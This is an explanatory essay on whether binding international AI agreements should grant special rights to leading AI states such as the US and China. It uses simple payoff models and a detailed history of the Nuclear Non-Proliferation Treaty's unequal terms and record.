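# Special rights for leading AI powers in binding agreements

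## The argument for unequal terms

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty in which states accept legal limits on the AI systems that they, or companies on their territory, may build and use. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several since 2023, mainly because they worry that advanced AI could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that humans could lose control of it. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build the most capable AI systems. At present, the only frontier states are the United States and China.

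A binding AI treaty without the frontier states would not cover the work that worries people most, but those states may well refuse the terms that everyone else accepts. Some people therefore favor offering them better terms, and point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five states kept nuclear weapons that the other members renounced. Opponents say that such privileges fix in law how states ranked at one moment, and that the other states remain at a disadvantage long after the ranking has changed.

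### What negotiators can offer

A special right is a right or exemption that an agreement gives to some members and denies to others. There are three main kinds:

- A **right to possess** lets a state hold or build what other members must give up. An AI treaty might, for example, let two states train models above a certain limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and forbid this to everyone else.
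- A **right to decide** gives a state power over the agreement's own decisions, through a veto, say, or a guaranteed seat on the governing council.
- An **exemption** lets a state leave certain activities, such as military ones, outside a rule that binds the other members.

Negotiators can also present a privilege as a grandfather right, which lets a state keep what it had or continue what it was doing before the agreement began. This looks more even-handed because the right applies to every member, but it benefits only those that had something to keep or continue.

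The main alternative is a side payment, which offers money, technology or trade access in return for joining, without any lasting difference in legal rights. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, cover developing countries' costs of complying.

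Whether a state needs any inducement depends on its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out of the agreement or leaves it. A strong outside option gives a state power even if it appears nowhere in the treaty text. The political scientist Erik Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining among states that all hold vetoes. In his model, a superpower that can act alone or with one ally gets agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed, though usually not on its preferred terms. So a frontier state might get much of what it wants under a treaty's ordinary rules, without any special right.

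### Five premises

The case for special rights in an AI agreement seems to need five claims:

1. The agreement fails unless the frontier states join.
2. The frontier states will not join on equal terms.
3. Special rights would change their decision.
4. The other members still gain from the agreement, and they will comply with it.
5. Over time, the special rights will not cost the other members more than the frontier states' participation is worth.

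The first is the least controversial. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent proposals and recommended a treaty of their own, which they say would have to include the United States and China to be effective. That is hard to dispute for limits on training the most capable models. It is less obvious for rules on matters such as how governments use AI on their own citizens, where a treaty among fifty other states could still do some good.

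The second premise is a claim about intentions, and the best witnesses are the frontier states themselves, who have an interest in the answer.

The third has to hold for both frontier states at once, and a right that attracts one may repel the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One of these, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

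The second claim in the fourth premise does not follow from the first, because a state can gain from an agreement and gain still more by cheating on it. The gain itself is also disputed. Proposals that rely on a club of technologically advanced states risk creating or deepening a global hierarchy, and Hatz notes that people have made the same criticism of the nuclear regime.

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess at signing, because it depends on how power will shift and how much the privileged activity will matter. Much of the disagreement about special rights concerns this premise.

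### A worked example

Suppose one leading state is negotiating with a group of others. The leader would get 10 units of benefit without an agreement but only 8 under equal terms, so it refuses equal terms. The others would gain 6 units if the leader joined, and nothing from an agreement without it.

The others now offer the leader a special right that raises its payoff by 3 and lowers theirs by 4. The leader joins because it gets 8 + 3 = 11, more than the 10 it would get with no agreement. The others get 6 − 4 = 2, more than the 0 they would get with no agreement.

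Three conditions make this work. The leader gets less from equal terms than from staying out (8 against 10), but more with the special right (11 against 10), and the others give up less by granting the right than they gain from the leader joining (4 against 6). The right is somewhat wasteful because the others give up 4 to provide the leader with 3. The parties therefore end up with 13 in total, rather than the 14 they would have had if the leader had accepted equal terms.

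Small changes to the numbers lead to very different verdicts.

| Case | Leader's outside option | Leader's payoff inside | Others' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | 10 | 8 | 0, because the leader refuses |
| Special right | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Special right, but the leader was bluffing | 7 | 11 | 2, when equal terms would have given 6 |
| Special right, and the leader later weakens | 6 | 11 | 2, when equal terms would now give 6 |
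| Special right, and the leader later grows stronger | 12 | 11 | 0, because the leader quits |
| Side payment of 3 instead of the right | 10 | 11 | 3 |

If the leader was bluffing and its outside option was really 7, it would have joined on equal terms. The others then gave up 4 by granting the right and gained nothing in return.

In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, the political scientist Johannes Urpelainen (2012) gives reasons to expect this. In the model, two states choose between shallow cooperation, which they can reverse fairly easily, and deep cooperation, which leaves some states dependent on their partner. Each state knows how dependent it would become, but its partner does not. A robust state, which would cope well, therefore has an incentive to claim that it is vulnerable. If its partner is also robust, the claim brings compensation, and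 if its partner is vulnerable, the claim lets it avoid paying any. Merely giving the states a forum to talk in does not help, and deep cooperation between a robust state and a vulnerable one can fail even when the gains would be more than enough to compensate the loser.

The leader in the example lies in the opposite direction, by exaggerating how well it would do alone. The problem is much the same, though, because only the leader knows the true figure and it gains by misleading the others. A costly signal could help. This is an action that does little harm to a state telling the truth but much more to one that is lying. Urpelainen doubts that suitable actions exist in the case modelled.

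Suppose the leader's outside option was worth 10 at the signing and falls to 6 some years later. Equal terms would then be enough to keep the leader in the agreement, but it still holds the special right and has no reason to give it up. This is called entrenchment, when a special right outlasts the balance of power that was the reason for granting it.

Entrenchment alone does not refute the fifth premise. The others are still 2 better off than with no agreement, so it makes sense for them to stay, even though they are 4 worse off than if they could start over. The premise fails outright only when the loss that the right imposes on them rises above 6. That seems possible for a right to build a technology whose military and economic value keeps rising, but much less likely for a guaranteed seat on a committee.

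If the leader grows stronger and its outside option rises to 12, it quits, and the others lose their 2. They could offer it a larger right to stay. If they still have to give up 4 for every 3 the leader receives, matching an outside option of 12 takes a right worth 4 to the leader. The others would give up about 5.3 to provide it and keep less than 1. If the outside option rises above 12.5, any right large enough to keep the leader would leave the others worse off than letting it quit.

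Supporters of special rights hope for durable compliance, in which members keep following the rules after their interests or relative power change. If a state only compares the benefits of staying with those of leaving, it will leave as soon as leaving benefits it more, so durable compliance must depend on something this comparison omits. One candidate is reputation, since a state that breaks its word may find it harder to make agreements later.

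Cooperation also changes members' outside options. Urpelainen gives the example of the 1988 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States. Canadian opponents feared that once their industry had reorganised around the American market, the United States could extract new concessions by threatening to cancel. Such dependence holds an agreement together, but the weaker members may be more dependent than the stronger one, and this gives the stronger one an opening to renegotiate.

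A side payment of 3 brings the leader to the same 11 and leaves the others with 3 rather than 2. Any payment above 2 would be enough. The others can also stop paying if the leader stops complying, whereas taking away a right usually requires amending the treaty.

Finding a suitable inducement for the leading AI powers is difficult. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich states pay poor ones, whereas in an AI agreement the rest of the world would be paying the two largest economies. Market access may be the most promising option. Scholefield and colleagues discuss sharing AI resources and technology mainly as a way to attract states that are behind, but they also cite a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing might appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the global market.

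### Why states join and why they stay

Three bodies of theory bear on these premises, and none of them supports all five.

Barrett starts from the fact that no authority above states can make them sign a treaty or keep one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving. Participation and compliance are different problems with a common solution. The worst breach a member has reason to commit is to act as it would outside the treaty. If the other members can credibly threaten a punishment that deters this, they can also deter smaller breaches, which call for smaller punishments.

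If that is right, a special right that makes membership better than exit for the leader should also discourage it from cheating. This assumes that the other members can detect a breach. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether a member is keeping its promises, are meant to make that possible.

Barrett (1998) sets out the formal version in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. In the simplest case, each country that cooperates gives up an amount *c* and provides a benefit *d* to every country, including itself. When *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets *dz* − *c*, and a free rider gets *dz*.

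If *c* is 10 and *d* is 3, four cooperating countries get 12 − 10 = 2 each. If one drops out, the other three would get 9 − 10 = −1 each by carrying on, so they stop. The defector then gets 0, so it does better to stay. With ten countries, each gets 30 − 10 = 20. If one drops out, the other nine still get 27 − 10 = 17 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop is not credible. The defector gets 27 instead of 20, and full cooperation breaks down.

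The larger group fails, even though each country in it has ten times as much to gain. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small.

The model treats all countries as identical, which makes no sense for frontier states. Without that assumption, the stronger the first of the five premises is, the more reason there is to doubt the second. If an AI agreement really is worthless without the leader, the other countries will abandon their own restraint once it leaves, just as the three remaining countries do in the small group. The leader then has no restraint to free-ride on. Its outside option is a world in which nobody, including its main rival, accepts limits, and this may be much worse for the leader than it admits.

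States can also deliberately make staying outside an agreement less attractive. The parties to the Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with trade restrictions, and when Russia looked likely to break the rules, the other parties hinted at the same penalty, which Barrett says worked. Such threats are credible only if carrying them out would not hurt the threatening states too badly. The rest of the world probably could not credibly threaten to cut off trade with both the United States and China, which may be part of the appeal of special rights.

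In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that comes out of a major war with a large advantage can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order. To build that order, the leading state must accept limits on its own power, because weaker states will otherwise fear domination or abandonment. In return, it locks them into arrangements that suit it. The United States did this after 1945 through bodies such as the United Nations and NATO, while trying to keep as much freedom of action as it could.

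Ikenberry's argument suggests that a leader might sign with modest special rights or none, because the agreement itself insures it against decline. The order among the industrial democracies outlived the Cold War, which gives some support to the idea that compliance can last. But the argument fits AI imperfectly. Ikenberry argues that institutions bind democracies more tightly than other states, and he is mostly concerned with a single leader after a war, whereas two rivals lead in AI and one of them is not a democracy.

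Ikenberry also asks why weaker states would sign at all if they expect the leader to decline, when they could wait for a better deal. The worked example gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose the leader's outside option stays at 10 for five years and then drops to 6 for ten, and treat the payoffs as yearly:

- If the others accept a permanent special right now, they get 2 a year for fifteen years, or 30.
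- If they hold out for equal terms, they get nothing for five years and then 6 a year for ten, or 60.
- If they grant a right that expires after five years, they get 10 and then 60, or 70.

Waiting looks good here only because the leader declines on schedule. If the leader never declines, holding out gains nothing. The calculation also leaves out any harm during the first five years that no later treaty could repair, and for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that harm may outweigh everything else. The expiring right has the best calculated result, but a leader that expects to weaken has a strong reason to refuse it, because it could not bargain for the same right again later.

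Lloyd Gruber, another political scientist, challenges the idea that states which join an institution must be better off. His *Ruling the World* centres on "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to benefit from an institution even if the others stay out. Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* summarises how it works. A few important states create an institution, which removes the option of keeping the old status quo. The remaining states can join or be left out, but they cannot return to the way things were. Those that join do so voluntarily, yet they may still be worse off than if nobody had created the institution.

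Gruber's evidence comes from the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Monetary System. On this account, Mexico would have preferred no trade agreement, and Italy and Britain no monetary system, but all three joined once others had moved ahead. Moe accepts the logic but notes that scholars may disagree about these cases because it is hard to calculate what each state expected to gain under the alternatives.

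Suppose, in the worked example, that the leader forms a technology club before any treaty talks, cutting other states off from advanced chips and leaving them 3 worse off. Joining on the leader's terms would then make them 2 better off, so they join, but they end up 1 worse off than they began. The fourth premise is therefore true if gains are measured from the day of signing, but false if they are measured from before the club existed.

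Some AI proposals could have this effect. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme by Trager and colleagues in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and they note that states would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China took part. A state that joins under this kind of pressure may well keep the rules, but probably only while exclusion would be expensive.

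### Four questions for each case

Real treaties do not come with payoffs attached, and nobody can rerun a negotiation without the special right to see what happens. The historical record can still answer four questions, at least roughly, and they apply equally to arms control, trade, the law of the sea and AI:

1. **Did the special right change the leading state's decision to join?** The useful evidence is what the state said and did before the right was on offer, and whether it had other reasons to sign. A state that received the right and stayed out anyway also counts against the third premise.
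2. **Did that state keep its side?** Special rights often come with duties, such as sharing technology or reducing what the right protects, and the leader may enjoy the right while neglecting the duty.
3. **Did the other members comply?** Here it matters whether they complied because they gained from the agreement or because leaving it had become too costly.
4. **Did the right end when power shifted?** The members may have renegotiated it, or it may have expired on a date fixed in the text. If it survived after its holder had lost the position that justified it, that is entrenchment, and one then has to ask what it cost the others.

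## What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave to five states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty is the standard example of leading states receiving better terms, but it is less clear that the five nuclear powers received them in return for joining.

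### The terms, article by article

The inequality in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), comes from Article IX. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. Any other state counts as non-nuclear, even if it tests a bomb later. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, links the fixed date to a worry that states could otherwise become nuclear-weapon states by building weapons after the treaty took effect.

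The five states have a right to nuclear weapons because the ban in Article II applies only to the other parties, though no article expressly grants that right. It resembles a grandfather right because it depends on a 1967 cutoff date, but it protects the five states' status as well as the stockpiles they had then, so they may also build more and better weapons.

Articles I and II contain the central promises. Under Article I, the five nuclear states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

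Article III requires only the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities to make sure none goes into weapons. All parties, including the five, promise not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties that can help others develop it promise to do so. Article V adds the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. The five would supply the explosions at a price that excluded research costs. Timerbaev says no state ever officially asked for one.

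Under Article VI, every party, not only the five, promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on general and complete disarmament. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the arms race. The article seems to require only negotiation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also conclude the negotiations.

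Article VIII gives each of the five states a veto over amendments. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's governing board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. The other members therefore cannot remove the five states' special right by outvoting them.

Article X gives all parties the same right to withdraw. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified documents, includes an American analyst's warning that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while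 in the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon.

### What Washington and Moscow wanted

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A month earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a secret Pentagon memorandum had listed eight countries that could probably build them within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany.

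Several of these were American allies, and American officials feared that an ally with its own bomb might drag the United States into a catastrophic war, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), a teaching text from a disarmament centre in Vienna. After China's first test in 1964, Soviet leaders worried that several nuclear-weapon states could soon border the Soviet Union.

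The two governments still took years to agree, mainly because of West Germany. The United States was planning for West Germany to take part in a NATO force with jointly owned nuclear weapons, and Soviet negotiators insisted that a treaty rule this out. The Americans were still giving the NATO force priority in 1964, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history. Each side proposed its own draft treaty in 1965, but neither settled the matter.

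The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reached a breakthrough in private talks in New York in the autumn of 1966. They agreed that nobody could transfer nuclear weapons to a group of states, but that NATO members could continue to plan together for nuclear war. President Johnson rejected a draft that mentioned military alliances, so the treaty used the phrase "any recipient whatsoever", which covers an alliance without naming one. The United States gave up the joint force, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to NATO's consultations.

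American and Soviet negotiators had nearly finished Articles I and II by Christmas 1966. The wider talks took place in Geneva, in a committee of eighteen states that the two countries co-chaired. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and refused to reopen the first two articles, so other governments could bargain only over the rest.

### What the other states asked for

Many of these governments felt that they were not really negotiating. In November 1967 a Swedish representative told the Americans of "deep and growing resentment" at the way the chairs were handling amendments. The main requests went well beyond drafting:

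- **West Germany** wanted to keep a joint European or NATO force possible, to rely on European inspectors, and to limit how long the treaty lasted. It had no seat on the committee, so Italy often spoke for it.
- **Italy** asked for a 15-year term and for cheap nuclear material from the nuclear powers. American intelligence reported Italian anger at the "second-class status" of non-nuclear states.
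- **Japan** wanted a clear commitment to disarmament and a conference every five years to review progress.
- **Sweden** wanted a package that included a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to the production of material for weapons.
- **India** wanted a credible guarantee against nuclear attack, which became more urgent after China tested a thermonuclear bomb in June 1967. It also wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons, and non-nuclear states to be free to build peaceful explosives.

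The **disarmament duty** has no deadline because the states that would have had to meet one controlled the draft. The August 1967 draft mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico then proposed an article that listed specific aims, including the destruction of all stockpiles. The two chairs adopted its general wording but dropped the list, arguing that a debate over specific measures could wreck the treaty. Sweden persuaded them to add "at an early date" and to put "nuclear" before "disarmament". Romania asked for concrete steps within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a meeting of its allies. In May 1968 a Soviet diplomat suggested stronger language, but the Americans objected and he did not insist. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, concludes that the article fell far short of what most non-nuclear states wanted.

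The treaty's initial 25-year term was a compromise between a permanent treaty and one that members could leave when it expired. The August 1967 draft had no end date. Italy's ambassador complained to US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent promise by the non-nuclear states would imply a political disparity with the nuclear powers. Rusk replied that the Soviet Union would probably accept no less than 25 years.

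American officials had their own reason to fear a short treaty term. Safeguards could detect a state diverting nuclear material to weapons, but could not stop it from making other preparations. In a talking paper in the National Security Archive, the officials argued that states would be more likely to make such preparations if the treaty might soon end, because none could be sure what the others intended.

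Italy's proposal would have renewed the treaty automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. The final text instead lets a majority decide, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Timerbaev points out that ending it was not an option. Italy had wanted each state to be able to opt out of renewal, but under the final text a state could be outvoted. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states had no further scheduled chance to withhold their consent.

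Safeguards caused two complaints. The first came from the non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, which already had its own inspectors and wanted to keep them. Article III therefore lets states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". A Soviet diplomat told a British colleague that Euratom was useful for keeping the Germans from making nuclear weapons.

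The second complaint was that inspections would put non-nuclear states at a commercial disadvantage. Timerbaev's account treats this as largely a cover story, since a government could respectably voice concern about its nuclear industry but not about losing the option of a bomb. American officials still took the complaint seriously. In December 1967, Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. Britain made a similar offer three days later.

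The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time. Gromyko had already told Rusk that inspecting the nuclear powers' reactors was irrelevant to the treaty. The IAEA's agreements with the five states took effect in 1978 for Britain, 1980 for the United States, 1981 for France, 1985 for the Soviet Union and 1989 for China. The IAEA had little money and inspected very few sites in these countries. The offers required very little of the nuclear powers and left the legal inequality in place, but Timerbaev thinks they helped to answer the charge of discrimination.

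| State or group | What it gained | What it gave up or failed to get |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer potential nuclear states, including allies; NATO nuclear planning continued | The joint NATO force |
| Soviet Union | A West German promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | A permanent treaty from the start |
| West Germany and Italy | A role for Euratom; a decision on extension after 25 years | The nuclear option; a right to leave at expiry |
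| Japan, Sweden and Mexico | Technology, review conferences and a duty to negotiate disarmament | Dates and specific disarmament measures |
| India | Very little of what it asked for | Nothing, because it stayed out |
| France and China | Nuclear-weapon status whenever they chose to join | Nothing until they joined in 1992 |

The General Assembly approved the treaty's text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and India were among those abstaining, according to the IAEA's record of the vote. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign on the opening day, and Timerbaev says they took five to seven years to complete their membership.

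### Who was paying whom

The common reading of this history is that the nuclear powers joined in return for a special right, which is partly true. Equal terms were not available, because the United States and the Soviet Union would not accept even a timetable for disarmament and so would certainly have refused a treaty that required them to disarm at once.

A state can insist on a condition for joining a treaty even if that condition isn't what persuades it to join. The five already had the weapons and would have kept them without any treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union also wrote the draft, and they wanted the treaty because it would restrain other states. Here the leaders were recruiting the other states, whereas in the worked example the other states had to attract a reluctant leader.

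The right to possess nuclear weapons did not attract France or China in 1968. They are the best test of its appeal, because they did not help to write the treaty and could have had the right simply by signing. Both stayed out for 24 years, and the treaty went ahead without them. The French representative told the General Assembly that France would behave as if it had signed, while China's government called the treaty a hoax. American officials had expected China to refuse, and in 1964 the arms control agency warned that insisting on Chinese membership would make any agreement impossible.

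Most of the evidence about payments suggests that they were meant to get non-nuclear states to join, rather than the five. When Italy proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material cheaply, the American delegation called it an expensive "bribe" for non-nuclear states to join. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the American Atomic Energy Commission, said of the expanded technology article that the "ransom" was getting somewhat out of control. The next part of the U.S. Department of State history has a chapter on "Problem Countries", and all nine countries listed there are outside the five. The superpowers also ratified the treaty partly to win over other states. Gromyko told Soviet leaders in 1969 that West German opponents were using the delay as an excuse, and that ratifying would remove it.

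The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a theory on this pattern in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the NPT was both a grand bargain, in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb for technology and a promise of disarmament, and a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Scholars had usually described it as one or the other. In their account, the superpowers had to coerce a few states, which was practical only because most of the others complied willingly.

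As Julia Macdonald summarises the argument in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers, but some wanted the bomb regardless of the consequences. The states willing to forgo it needed to know that someone would stop the others.

In an invented example, country A wants a bomb only if its neighbour B has one. If B has none, building a bomb would leave A 1 worse off. If B has one, A loses 5 without a bomb and only 3 if it builds one. B gains 2 from having a bomb, whatever A does. Without outside pressure, B builds a bomb, and so does A. If the superpowers threaten B with a penalty of 3, building would leave B 1 worse off, so it doesn't build. A then has no reason to build either, so the superpowers don't need to threaten A.

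The threat fails if one superpower protects B and makes up its loss of 3. B then gains 2 again, and both neighbours build. The theory therefore requires the superpowers to collude, not merely to dislike the spread of nuclear weapons. It also requires states like B to be rare, because threatening dozens of them would be too great a burden.

Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of certain states. For example, the official American history describes a November 1967 discussion between the American and Soviet chairs about which countries had to join. The Soviet representative called West Germany essential, and the American added Israel and Egypt. They agreed to keep any understanding on this unwritten.

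The theory is weaker on why the collusion began when it did. Coe and Vaynman trace it to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused, France within NATO and China for the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer, thinks instead that the Soviet Union cared mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers needed to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The negotiating record seems to support Nuti on Soviet motives. On either account, the two superpowers had their own reasons to want the treaty and needed no inducement to join.

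On the first of the four questions, the special right does not seem to have changed any nuclear power's decision in 1968, which weakens the NPT as a precedent for using special rights to bring leading states into an AI agreement. The NPT does show that leading states can keep what they have, write rules that mainly restrain others, and offer enough in return that most states sign. How well those states complied, and how India later got access to nuclear trade without joining, are separate matters.

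The difference matters for the AI drafts modelled on the treaty. If the United States and China both wanted to stop other states from building the most capable AI, they would have much the same motive as the superpowers of 1968, and the precedent would fit quite well. If the aim is to limit what the two of them build, the closest parallel is Article VI, in which the non-nuclear states got no deadline.

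Even the first kind of agreement would need two leading powers to enforce it together. Macdonald asks whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is already eroding the cooperation that supports the nuclear rules.

The leading AI powers would also need something safe to offer. In 1968 the nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology, on the theory that inspectors could keep it from being used for weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that AI safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not do what people intend, so separating military from peaceful uses is not the main difficulty. Sharing the most capable models as compensation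 could therefore spread the danger the agreement was meant to contain.

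## Whether the nuclear bargain held

Nearly all non-nuclear states have kept their promise under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states have cut their arsenals a good deal since the Cold War, but they have never accepted a deadline for disarmament, and in 2026 they would not endorse a call to negotiate urgently.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there could be as many as 25. Scheinman (2021) calls the outcome remarkable and notes that the total was the same as thirty years earlier, because South Africa had given up its bombs and North Korea had acquired some.

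Of the four newcomers, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew. No country that remains in the treaty as a non-nuclear state is known to have the bomb.

A secret Pentagon list from 1963 named eight countries that officials thought could build nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India and Israel later built them, but Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not. Robichaud's account in Asterisk lists Australia and South Africa instead of Canada and Italy. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them in 1989.

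The forecasts are a poor baseline, though, because many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. The CIA still saw ten more candidates after India's first test in 1974, when the treaty had been in force for four years. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to build a bomb. If the forecasters overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, the treaty deserves less credit for the gap between 25 and nine.

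### How much the treaty changed

The simplest test of the treaty, comparing members with non-members, can overstate its effect because states choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join. The other 20 stay out, and ten of them build a bomb. The treaty would look extremely effective even though it changed nobody's behaviour, because half of the non-members built a bomb and no member did.

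*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Treating each country in each year as one observation, they built a statistical model of the country's circumstances, including how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar in the model and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

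Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those chances were constant and independent each year, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within a decade, compared with roughly one in nine members. They also found that membership had a significant effect on whether states acquired the weapons.

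Matching can only correct for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Two countries may look identical in the model even though only one has nuclear ambitions, and that country may be the one that stayed out of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this problem, but their sensitivity tests suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Very few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can also change a finding.

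The CSIS analysis divides members into three types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or for access to technology, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third type, a later government regretted that its predecessor had joined but did not want to reveal its plans by expelling the inspectors. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, and the data don't show how many members belong to each. The analysis still calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but says statistics will probably never settle the question.

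Even a precise estimate of the treaty's effect would not show whether its unequal terms helped. Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the effect of belonging to the treaty. Every non-nuclear member joined on the same unequal terms, so they could not compare these members with states under an equal treaty.

Alliances are the strongest rival explanation. Of the five countries on the Pentagon's list that never built a bomb, four were American allies. Gartzke and Kroenig cite Bleek and Lorber (2014) in support of the idea that a nuclear power's promise of protection makes its allies less likely to build their own weapons. Robichaud describes the arrangement as transactional, since countries had to give up their nuclear ambitions to be protected by NATO or the Soviet Union. Sweden had no such alliance and gave up the bomb anyway, so alliances cannot be the whole explanation.

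Export controls, sanctions and military force also mattered. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for sensitive exports. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence and thinks these later measures made the fence much harder to cross.

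The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also supports other restraints on the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors working under it supply much of the evidence for sanctions, and membership helps a state that is willing to forgo nuclear weapons reassure its neighbours. Regional agreements also helped. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. The NPT probably restrained some states, but much of its effect seems to have depended on American protection and on powerful states' willingness to punish cheating.

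### North Korea and Iran

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea has withdrawn.

The second claim is true but makes the bargain look more successful than it was. North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. An American analyst had warned of a similar route in the 1960s. Iraq also ran a secret programme while it was a member, and UN inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War.

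These failures exposed a weakness in the original safeguards, under which each country declares the sites and materials that inspectors may check. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it.

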